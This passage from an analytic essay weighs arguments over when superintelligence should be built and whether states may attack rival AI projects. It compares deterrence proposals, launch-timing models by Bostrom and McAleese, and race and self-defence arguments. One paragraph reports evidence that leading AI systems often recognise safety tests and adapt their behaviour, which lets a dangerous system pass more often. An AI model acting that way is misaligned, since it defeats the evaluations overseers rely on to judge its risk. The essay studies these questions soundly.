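The harm from preventive force against an AI project depends on the method. Ruining a training run might cost a company money and injure nobody, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a use of force. A missile strike would kill people at the site, and if it led to war between nuclear powers, it could kill millions who have nothing to do with AI. Lawyers who require an identifiable attack before force is lawful would reject the strike. Oakley's conditions might allow it if the rival had a record of attacks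 through proxies and was about to become too strong to challenge.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the prediction into three steps, using a scenario in which the United States is in the lead and China tries to stop it.

| Step | His estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
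| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation and has no clear moment to act |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its work to protected sites |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that these pressures slow AI by six months or more. By his definitions, however, the delay already happens at the second step, so its chance is 42 per cent. That includes a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make the dangerous outcome two-thirds as likely as the successful one (25 per cent).

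He does not say whether governments should want this arrangement. He thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how good a future shared with China would be.

### What raises the pressure to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two RAND researchers, study Delaney's second step more fully in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask what leaders are likely to do, whether or not it would be justified. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the later version in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

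| Variable | Raises the pressure | Lowers the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI brings large, rapid and lasting advantages to whoever has it first | AI spreads slowly, so a state that is behind expects to catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | AI development depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed, protected and duplicated |
| Cost of an attack | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect heavy losses or escalation |
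| Expected conflict with the rival | Leaders expect war or extreme demands once the rival is stronger | Leaders expect to live with a stronger rival |

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* repeats both judgements. The second is a problem for the deterrence proposal, which depends on the trailing state being willing to attack. While the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, some Americans urged a preventive war to protect it, but the government rejected the idea. That one case fits both conclusions, but it is weak evidence of how leaders would act if they thought AI mattered more than the bomb did.

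The low estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Clark warns that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to strike. Scher and colleagues hope leaders who understand the danger will agree to a halt. The outcome probably depends on which danger leaders believe in. Leaders who think superintelligence will kill everyone, including its builders, have a reason to stop building it, while those who think it will make its owner supreme have a reason to build it and to attack anyone who is ahead.

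### Resilience and mutual restraint

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues criticised the deterrence proposal soon after it appeared, in a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In his later essay, Mazarr repeats their objections:

1. The threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.
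2. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
3. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could prevent the strike altogether, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.
4. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

He adds that the Cold War analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas this plan depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

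Delaney has partial replies to the first two objections. AI computing is concentrated in few places for now, and a state does not need to destroy all of it to cause a long delay. A vague threshold can also deter. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were before anyone fired a missile. This reply assumes that the United States would interpret the sabotage correctly, and the critics' fourth objection is that it might not.

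Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and above all make its AI industry and society hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it.

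Both depend partly on how AI develops, but Mazarr's plan depends on it more. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state suddenly gains complete dominance. He admits that a single decisive threshold could change this, and that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Delaney explains that promises are hard to believe because ordinary international pressure can no longer make a state keep its word once it has overwhelming power.

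Scher and colleagues do not consider resilience a sufficient answer to superintelligence. They expect AI to make some forms of attack, possibly including biological weapons, much cheaper than any defence. Even where defence eventually wins, critical systems may be exposed in the meantime. Their deeper disagreement with Mazarr is about accidents. Mazarr expects a series of serious but separate incidents that a prepared society can survive, while they expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that nobody can recover from a failure.

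Mazarr has the better case against threats between rival governments, because his worries about misreading a rival do not depend on how fast AI advances. But resilience could make an accident harder to prevent. Protecting and scattering data centres gives other states less reason to attack them, but also makes them harder to shut down by force if someone inside is about to lose control of a system. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour the deterrence plan should want remote data centres that others can sabotage with little loss of life, while people who want America to race should want protected ones.

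### The symmetry problem

Suppose that two hostile states are both able to build superintelligence. The first argues that its rival will probably build it within a few years, that defence will then be impossible, and that it must therefore get there first. Its project exposes the rival's people to the danger of domination and to the transition risk, which is the one-off chance that creating superintelligent AI ends in catastrophe. The rival can argue in the same way that it faces a distant but catastrophic threat, that its chance to stop the threat is disappearing, and that it is therefore justified in using force. If a distant threat justifies defensive action, the first state's argument for building early also supports the rival's attack.

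Honest disagreement about safety is enough to give two governments a reason to attack each other's AI projects. For example, each might put the chance of its own project ending in catastrophe at 5 per cent and its rival's at 30 per cent. By its own estimates, each would then lower the danger by 25 percentage points if it finished first, and destroying the rival's project is one way to do that. RAND compares the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side may hurry because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. A government that expects an attack on its project has a further reason to hurry and to hide its work, which will make its rival more afraid.

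Luban's proposed limits would do little to restrict preventive force against AI projects. He would let only a rogue state's potential victims strike it first, but if superintelligence threatens everyone, every state is a potential victim. The treaty includes this premise, stating that superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten all parties.

The proposals do offer one real solution, because they require the states enforcing the halt to obey it too. A government that has stopped its own project is not bombing its rival's in order to win. This breaks the symmetry between members as long as each believes that the others have stopped. It reassures outsiders less, because under the plan by Scher and colleagues, states could keep using existing AI under supervision. The countries with the best systems would therefore keep them while forbidding others to train better ones, which an outsider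 might reasonably see as another way to dominate.

A government that wants to build early could also reply that bombing a staffed data centre will almost certainly kill people, while building a system only exposes them to a risk, and imposing a risk is usually easier to justify than killing. This reply is sound if the risk is small. But the government began by claiming that a rival's project would be a catastrophic threat, so it has to explain why its own would not be. Since the rival can also claim good intentions, and neither side can verify the other's, the government would need evidence of its system's safety that the rival could check. Providing it would mean letting the rival see inside the project the government is trying to finish first.

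## The case for accepting AI risk now to prevent later catastrophes

Some people accept that superintelligence could end in disaster and still want it fairly soon, because they think a world without it is dangerous too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Catastrophic threats, such as engineered pandemics and great-power wars, will keep arising.
2. A superintelligent system that did what its makers intended would greatly reduce them.
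3. Creating such a system carries a transition risk, which falls as safety research advances.
4. Waiting lowers that risk but leaves everyone exposed to the other threats for longer.
5. Further waiting would now cost more safety than it buys.
6. So it is better to accept the transition risk now.

In this argument, as in the expected-harm argument for preventive war, it does not matter how near any particular catastrophe is. For a pandemic that may come in forty years, only its probability in each year matters. Most of the disagreement is about whether further waiting would do more harm than good, and simple mathematics shows what the answer depends on.

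### When waiting stops paying

Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than the AI system in question. Let *r* be the transition risk. Suppose that safety research reduces *r* from its starting value *r0* at a constant proportional rate *s* per year, so that after *t* years *r* = *r0* × e^(−*st*). Suppose also that a successful launch permanently ends the background hazard.

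Humanity then has to survive *t* years of waiting and the launch itself. Its chance of doing both is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*).

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by *s* × *r*. It also costs *h* × (1 − *r*), because a background catastrophe destroys only the chance of success that humanity would otherwise have had. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal when *s* × *r* = *h* × (1 − *r*), which rearranges to

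*r* = *h* / (*h* + *s*).

The best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to this level, or now if it is already lower. If it is higher, the wait is (1/*s*) × ln(*r0*/*r*) years.

For example, suppose that the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the transition risk is 10 per cent today, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent, which the transition risk reaches after about 23 years. Launching then gives humanity a 96.7 per cent chance of survival, against 90 per cent for launching today. Waiting 50 years would be a much smaller mistake than launching today, since the chance would still be 95.1 per cent.

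| Background hazard per year | Yearly cut in transition risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 23 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 8 years |

If the background hazard is ten times higher, there is almost no reason to wait. The wait is also shorter when safety research is either slow, because waiting adds little safety, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

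The model makes two assumptions that favour AI. The first is that success ends the background hazard. If it only halved the hazard, and the aim were to make humanity last as long as possible, the threshold in the first row would fall to 0.5 per cent and the wait would grow to 30 years. The second is that only AI can lower the hazard. Under that assumption, even a very dangerous system is eventually worth launching, because a constant hazard is certain to end in catastrophe if it lasts long enough.

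The value of *h* also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears a nuclear attack on its own country may put the yearly danger at 1 per cent, although the danger to humanity is far smaller. It would launch at a transition risk of 9 per cent, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8 per cent might make everyone less safe, because that government would then launch.

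### Binder's and McAleese's models

Binder published a minimal model of this kind in 2021. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch in Binder's model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The example above fits this rule. After 23 years, the chance of a successful launch is about 99 per cent, and another year of research would raise it by a thousandth of its value, which equals the yearly hazard.

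In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) instead guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay would also prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he puts the total risk from these at about 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it would add to the risk from other dangers.

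The two models treat progress in safety differently. If the transition risk falls by a full percentage point every year, and the background hazard is below that, each further year of waiting lowers the total risk until the fiftieth, when the transition risk reaches zero. If research instead removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls at the same pace at first but then more slowly. With a background hazard of 0.09 per cent, the best time to launch is then after about 120 years, at a transition risk of 4 per cent. McAleese calls his straight line a guess and expects the returns from research to diminish eventually, and the steady proportional fall is also an assumption.

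McAleese thinks the best case for speed comes from the dangers of new technologies, above all engineered pandemics. A successful superintelligence could manage the other technologies, so if it came first, humanity would have to survive only its creation, rather than each technology in turn and then AI as well. But he objects that putting AI first leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is called differential technological development. This is hard to coordinate, but if it worked, it would lower the background risk without anyone having to launch a superintelligence.

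### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to existential risk, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but without it he risks a fatal heart attack every day, and eventually one will kill him. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

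He considers only people who are alive now, and first asks whether they should prefer an immediate launch to no launch at all. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If a launch succeeded, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. The launch raises life expectancy if

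(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure does not mean that people should accept such a risk if they could wait for a lower one. Bostrom therefore asks how long they should wait, using a model much like the one above. In place of the background hazard he puts ordinary mortality of 1 in 40 a year, which a successful launch reduces to 1 in 1,400. His formula gives these delays:

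| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

He then varies the assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, they should wait longer, since a very long life is worth less to them. A discount of 3 per cent a year lowers the acceptable risk from about 19 to 15 per cent when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. People who value extra years less as their lives get longer should also be more cautious. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner. So should a society that gives priority to the worst off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

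Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly towards a system that is ready to launch and then slow down before full deployment, in his phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until such a system exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it does, they can examine the system itself and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects a burst of safety progress for some weeks or months, a year of good progress after that, and then a slowdown. A pause of a few months or years is therefore worth most when the system first exists.

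He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. A developer that can run such tests should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents evidence, including OpenAI's system card (safety document) for GPT-6 Astra, that leading AI systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A dangerous system that did this would pass more often than Bostrom's model allows.

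Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, along with more exotic considerations such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He adds that nobody can simply set the timing of superintelligence, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up, making progress explosive once the pause ended. It could also become a permanent ban or leave behind an oppressive system of enforcement. He is more favourable to a leading developer slowing down to take extra precautions while it is ahead, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up.

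### Ageing, not pandemics or war

Bostrom's result comes almost entirely from ordinary mortality. With *h* at 2.5 per cent and *s* at 10 per cent, the basic formula gives a threshold of 0.025/0.125, or 20 per cent. His own version gives about 19 per cent, partly because it converts the 10 per cent yearly cut into a slightly higher continuous rate and partly because some mortality remains after a successful launch. The earlier example, in which the hazard was a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, gave a threshold of 1 per cent.

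Adding the 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe to ordinary mortality raises Bostrom's threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent, so preventing pandemics and wars justifies about half a percentage point of extra risk. The threshold depends far more on the promise of longer life. If success raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be about 6 per cent.

The disease in the surgery analogy is therefore ageing. If the only threats were a pandemic or a nuclear war, it would be better to wait decades until AI could be developed more safely.

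Whether ordinary deaths belong in the calculation depends on what the launch is meant to protect. When people die of old age, others are born and humanity continues, so someone concerned with humanity's survival would not count those deaths as part of the hazard. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, once future generations are counted.

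### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to limit his analysis to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". If a critic objects that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies, while politicians and AI executives may read the paper as advice. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave one without that restriction for a future that may never come.

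The complaint is partly unfair, since Bostrom announces the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. But some of his most memorable sentences, including the one about surgery, omit it, and people are more likely to repeat those than the appendices. Bostrom replied to similar criticism online, saying he did not endorse the perspective as the whole truth. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each voice implies. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people thousands of years from now. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

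A modest concern for later generations can undo the recommendation to hurry, even when most of the weight goes to people now alive. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent today and research removes a tenth of it each year. On Bostrom's formula, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait about eight months and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. One critic proposed that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If they would, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent.

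Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures people's lifespans and wellbeing but ignores most of what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Launching anyway, on the assumption that such people misunderstand their own interests, would be paternalistic. He also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

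Other readers attacked particular assumptions:

- Death is the worst outcome in the model, but a badly made or badly controlled superintelligence might keep people alive in servitude. Counting such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.
- Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of people who die. The formula would then approve of killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average life would rise from 40 years to 42.
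- Medicine might extend life without superintelligence. If it cut yearly mortality to 1 in 400, the 19 per cent threshold would fall below 2 per cent.

Bostrom largely agrees with the point about medicine. He replied that progress against ageing would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but that it had been slow so far. In the paper he finds that even a sudden fall in mortality lengthens the best pause only moderately, mainly because he discounts the future and expects safety research to slow down soon after the system exists. The objection about killing 97 per cent of people is harder to answer within his framework, because a calculation of average lifespan does not show who loses so that others can gain.

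### How large the background hazard is

McAleese relies on Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If we spread each estimate evenly over a hundred years, the launch formula gives the corresponding waiting time. The last two columns assume, as before, that transition risk is 10 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year.

| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
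|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 92 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 69 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 34 years |
| All dangers except AI | About 1 in 11 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 24 years |

Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, assuming serious efforts to control it. His estimates are one careful person's judgements, and the true figures could be several times higher or lower. Spreading the risk evenly over time is also a simplification, since the danger from a new technology may arrive all at once. But the result is fairly robust. Even if the hazard from everything except AI were three times what Ord's figures imply, the threshold would be about 2.7 per cent and the wait about 13 years.

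Ord counts only disasters from which humanity would never recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people might not qualify, but anyone alive today has good reason to fear it. Including such disasters raises the hazard for existing people, though by less than one might think. A 1 per cent chance every year of a disaster that killed a tenth of the population would add 0.1 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of dying, which is already 2.5 per cent.

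Estimates of the transition risk also vary widely. McAleese reports one survey in which experts gave an average chance of 18 per cent that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and another in which the median was 5 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when states would choose to pause, uses 15 per cent for catastrophes including extinction and permanent loss of human control. With a background hazard of 0.09 per cent, all three figures are far above the level below which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

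### Whether AI lowers the hazard or raises it

The argument assumes that AI reduces other threats. Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. But less capable systems will come first, and he accepts that they might make the world more dangerous. Specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal pathogens, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to cause a war. Rendall and colleagues report similar warnings that AI could favour attackers, including small groups that want to invent new biological weapons. Bostrom adds that better medicine would help much more slowly, because treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

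This evidence about biological weapons consists of informed warnings, not measurements of harm, and what it supports depends on whether dangerous systems are already widespread. Once they are, a higher background hazard is a reason to launch a protective superintelligence sooner, and Bostrom uses it that way. If the hazard rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the acceptable transition risk would rise from 1 to 9 per cent. Before such systems exist, the prospect of a higher hazard is a reason not to build them, or not to release them without safeguards. A developer that spread dangerous tools and then cited the danger as a reason to hurry would be relying on a hazard it had helped to create.

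Policy can also reduce the hazard directly. McAleese recommends work on every existential risk, partly because a safer world could wait longer for AI. If better defences halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the acceptable risk from the transition to AI would also fall.

### How much safety a delay buys

How fast safety research reduces the transition risk matters as much as the hazard, and nobody has measured it. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a model around this uncertainty. It starts from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which describes an 18-month period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the group's example, developing at full speed through that period has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a loss of human control.

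Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the chance of catastrophe to about 1 per cent a month while delaying development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not take the lead. In his scenario the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company used all of its computing power for safety, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

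He then tests a plan in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the development path it would otherwise have followed. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, the repeat needs a smaller share of it, and the rest can continue to improve safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

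If that is roughly right, a one-year delay greatly improves safety, and it is false that waiting longer does more harm than good. But the AI Futures Project's figures are judgements, and Gan assumes that what researchers learn about today's models will protect later ones. He also distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of using existing models. A pause prevents the first while it lasts, but the second continues.

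In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. According to Gan, Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could give researchers a year or two for alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. He also argued that present models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Under the launch formula, that strengthens the case for a pause, because faster research lowers the level of risk at which launching becomes better than waiting. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

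### Building first to forestall a rival

Trump's remark belongs to another version of the argument, in which the catastrophe to prevent is a rival's victory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. He concluded that the United States should stay well ahead of China, and that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then use its strength to establish an international safety regime.

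Fear of a rival can justify accepting very large risks. Suppose that the rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of building advanced AI first, and that research removes a tenth of the transition risk each year. If the rival's victory is as bad as extinction, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 50 per cent. If it is only half as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. Few governments would admit to accepting such odds, but this is why a race makes them tempting.

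It also treats the rival's progress as a fixed fact about the world, like the yearly chance of an asteroid. The rival may be hurrying because it fears the government that is making the calculation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build their criticism on this point. They grant the two assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

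- Technology that could defeat a nuclear power would have to overcome its ability to retaliate, which gives the rival a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise others could keep up. Fast growth is also when developers are most likely to lose control, and a system able to beat a superpower's army would be a mortal danger to its own makers.
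- Whoever controlled the system would have unprecedented power at home as well, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

Someone who favours racing could answer that the assumptions are only partly true, but that would weaken the reason to race. If the advantage would be large but not decisive, coming second is less terrible. The rival might also fail to notice the danger in time, but a rival that has not noticed it is probably not racing.

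Rendall and colleagues, like Burdette and Demelash, doubt that a rival would attack, but they think a race could lead to war in other ways. A race would speed up the development of military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a government that feared falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were the stronger one. The race might therefore increase the danger of war, which building first was supposed to prevent.

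They also question Aschenbrenner's plan for using the lead, which depends on the US government wanting to use it for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. China does not yet seem to be racing, at least in public, but it may start if American officials act as though it already is.

The RAND comparison of the race to a prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and hurries only because it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a related result by modelling how each state responds to its rival's policy. Even a purely selfish state does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a certain level. At lower risk it may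 still be tempted to race, so its choice depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders believe the technology is.

A trust dilemma is easier to escape, but only if each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that they can, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI and would need enormous resources. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would make secret projects much harder to detect. They therefore put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if other forms of cooperation failed, and would make whoever launched first more likely to know how to do so safely.

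## Whether defensive reasoning can justify accepting AI risk

Suppose the calculation favours building superintelligence soon. This would not require wild assumptions, since *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity. A government that launched on this basis would probably claim to be defending its people against pandemics and war. It matters whether that claim is true, because supporters of an early launch would have much less to prove if it counted as self-defence than if they had to show that it was the lesser evil. Ruth, for example, may kill her attacker if nothing less will save her, although this saves only one life, and she owes him no compensation.

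### Three feared threats

Building an AI system does not use force against anyone, so the rules of self-defence apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because the builder endangers people to avert a harm and owes them a justification.

In a natural pandemic nobody attacks anybody, so no one is liable. The AI risk would fall on everyone, including people whom the pandemic would have spared. Another pandemic will almost certainly come, but none is known to be about to start. Developers could also wait and build the same system in ten years, probably more safely. A pandemic could permanently remove that option only by wrecking industrial civilisation, which Ord's estimate for natural dangers makes very unlikely. AI can help against an outbreak only if it already exists, so the last chance to be ready for the next pandemic may be passing now. But the same is true of vaccines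 and hospital beds, and it shows only that someone should prepare early.

Someone would be responsible for an engineered pandemic. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise, which are now more widespread. They also combine two forecasts from the website Metaculus into a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100.

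Anyone who knowingly released such a pathogen would be liable to a great deal of defensive harm, but an AI project would endanger everyone else too. Suppose that 1,000 people alive today would one day join such an attack, and that a launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The launch would then kill 80 million people on average, of whom ten would be liable, so liability would justify almost none of the risk.

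Nobody can identify a specific biological attack that is about to happen, so lawyers such as O'Meara and Lubell would not recognise a case of self-defence. Delaying AI would leave everyone vulnerable for longer, but there is no known date after which it would come too late. AI may also give attackers the means to carry out an attack. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's July 2025 warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens.

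War with a known rival comes closest to self-defence. If the rival's leaders had decided on aggression, McMahan would hold them liable, and many of their soldiers too, to a lesser degree. But the United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, so if either built superintelligence out of fear of the other, more than three-quarters of the people at risk would live in neither country. Harm to the leaders would have to meet only the narrow limit of proportionality, but the risk to everyone else would have to meet the much stricter wide limit. So even proof that the rival was planning a war would hardly reduce what the builder had to justify.

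An AI project is also hard to justify under any requirement that the threat be imminent, because the project takes years. If war is about to break out, a new project will usually finish too late to prevent it, and one that starts early enough has to start before anyone can identify the war it is meant to prevent.

The strongest part of the defensive case is the danger of delay, since a rival that built superintelligence first might be able to stop anyone else from doing so. But the rival's speed depends partly on what the government that fears it does. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) examines a similar excuse, that a company may mistreat the emulated human minds it creates because its competitors will otherwise win. It calls this excuse perversely self-fulfilling, because companies that act on it create the competition they fear, but it does not treat this objection as decisive.

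*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that developers with better intentions should not hold back too much, because several very rich organisations with worse aims will carry on whatever happens. This is a good argument if those organisations would in fact carry on, but nearly every developer can use it, since few think their own intentions are bad.

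We can now apply the four theories of why self-defence requires imminence to an early launch.

| Purpose of imminence | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | War with a known rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that force is necessary | Fails, because there is time to try safer measures | Fails unless safer measures have proved inadequate | Might succeed if the rival will certainly build first and will not agree to stop |
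| Start of aggression | Fails, because there is no aggressor | Fails, because no identified person has begun an attack | Fails until the rival begins some aggression, and then covers only those responsible |
| Division of authority with the state | Public health authorities should decide, not a company | Police and governments should decide, not a company | A government should go to the Security Council; whether it may act if the Council does not is disputed |
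| Safeguard against error | Fails, because nobody can test the forecast of what AI will do | Fails, because nobody can test the forecast of the attack or of what AI will do | Fails, because outsiders cannot check the forecast of war or of the rival's progress |

Only the necessity theory gives real support to launching early, and only when the threat comes from a rival. That support depends on a prediction about what the rival would do if the builder stopped. Launching early also raises a problem of authority that states at war do not have. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a company that decides by itself to expose the world to a risk of catastrophe in order to protect it looks rather like the "homicidal self-help" that worried the judges in Judy Norman's case. A government has more authority over its own citizens, but none over the billions of people abroad who would share the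 risk.

Supporters of early launch may object that the threat need not be imminent, because the project attacks no one. But they then cannot also justify the project by the special permission that self-defence gives against attackers.

### When nobody is liable

Someone who endangers a person who is not liable to be harmed can argue that doing so is the lesser evil. He can also argue that she has no complaint, because the project is good for her too or because she has agreed to it.

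Shulman and Thornley supply figures that the lesser-evil argument needs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they take a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war, a 3 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic on that scale and a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster. The combined chance is at least 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. That gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

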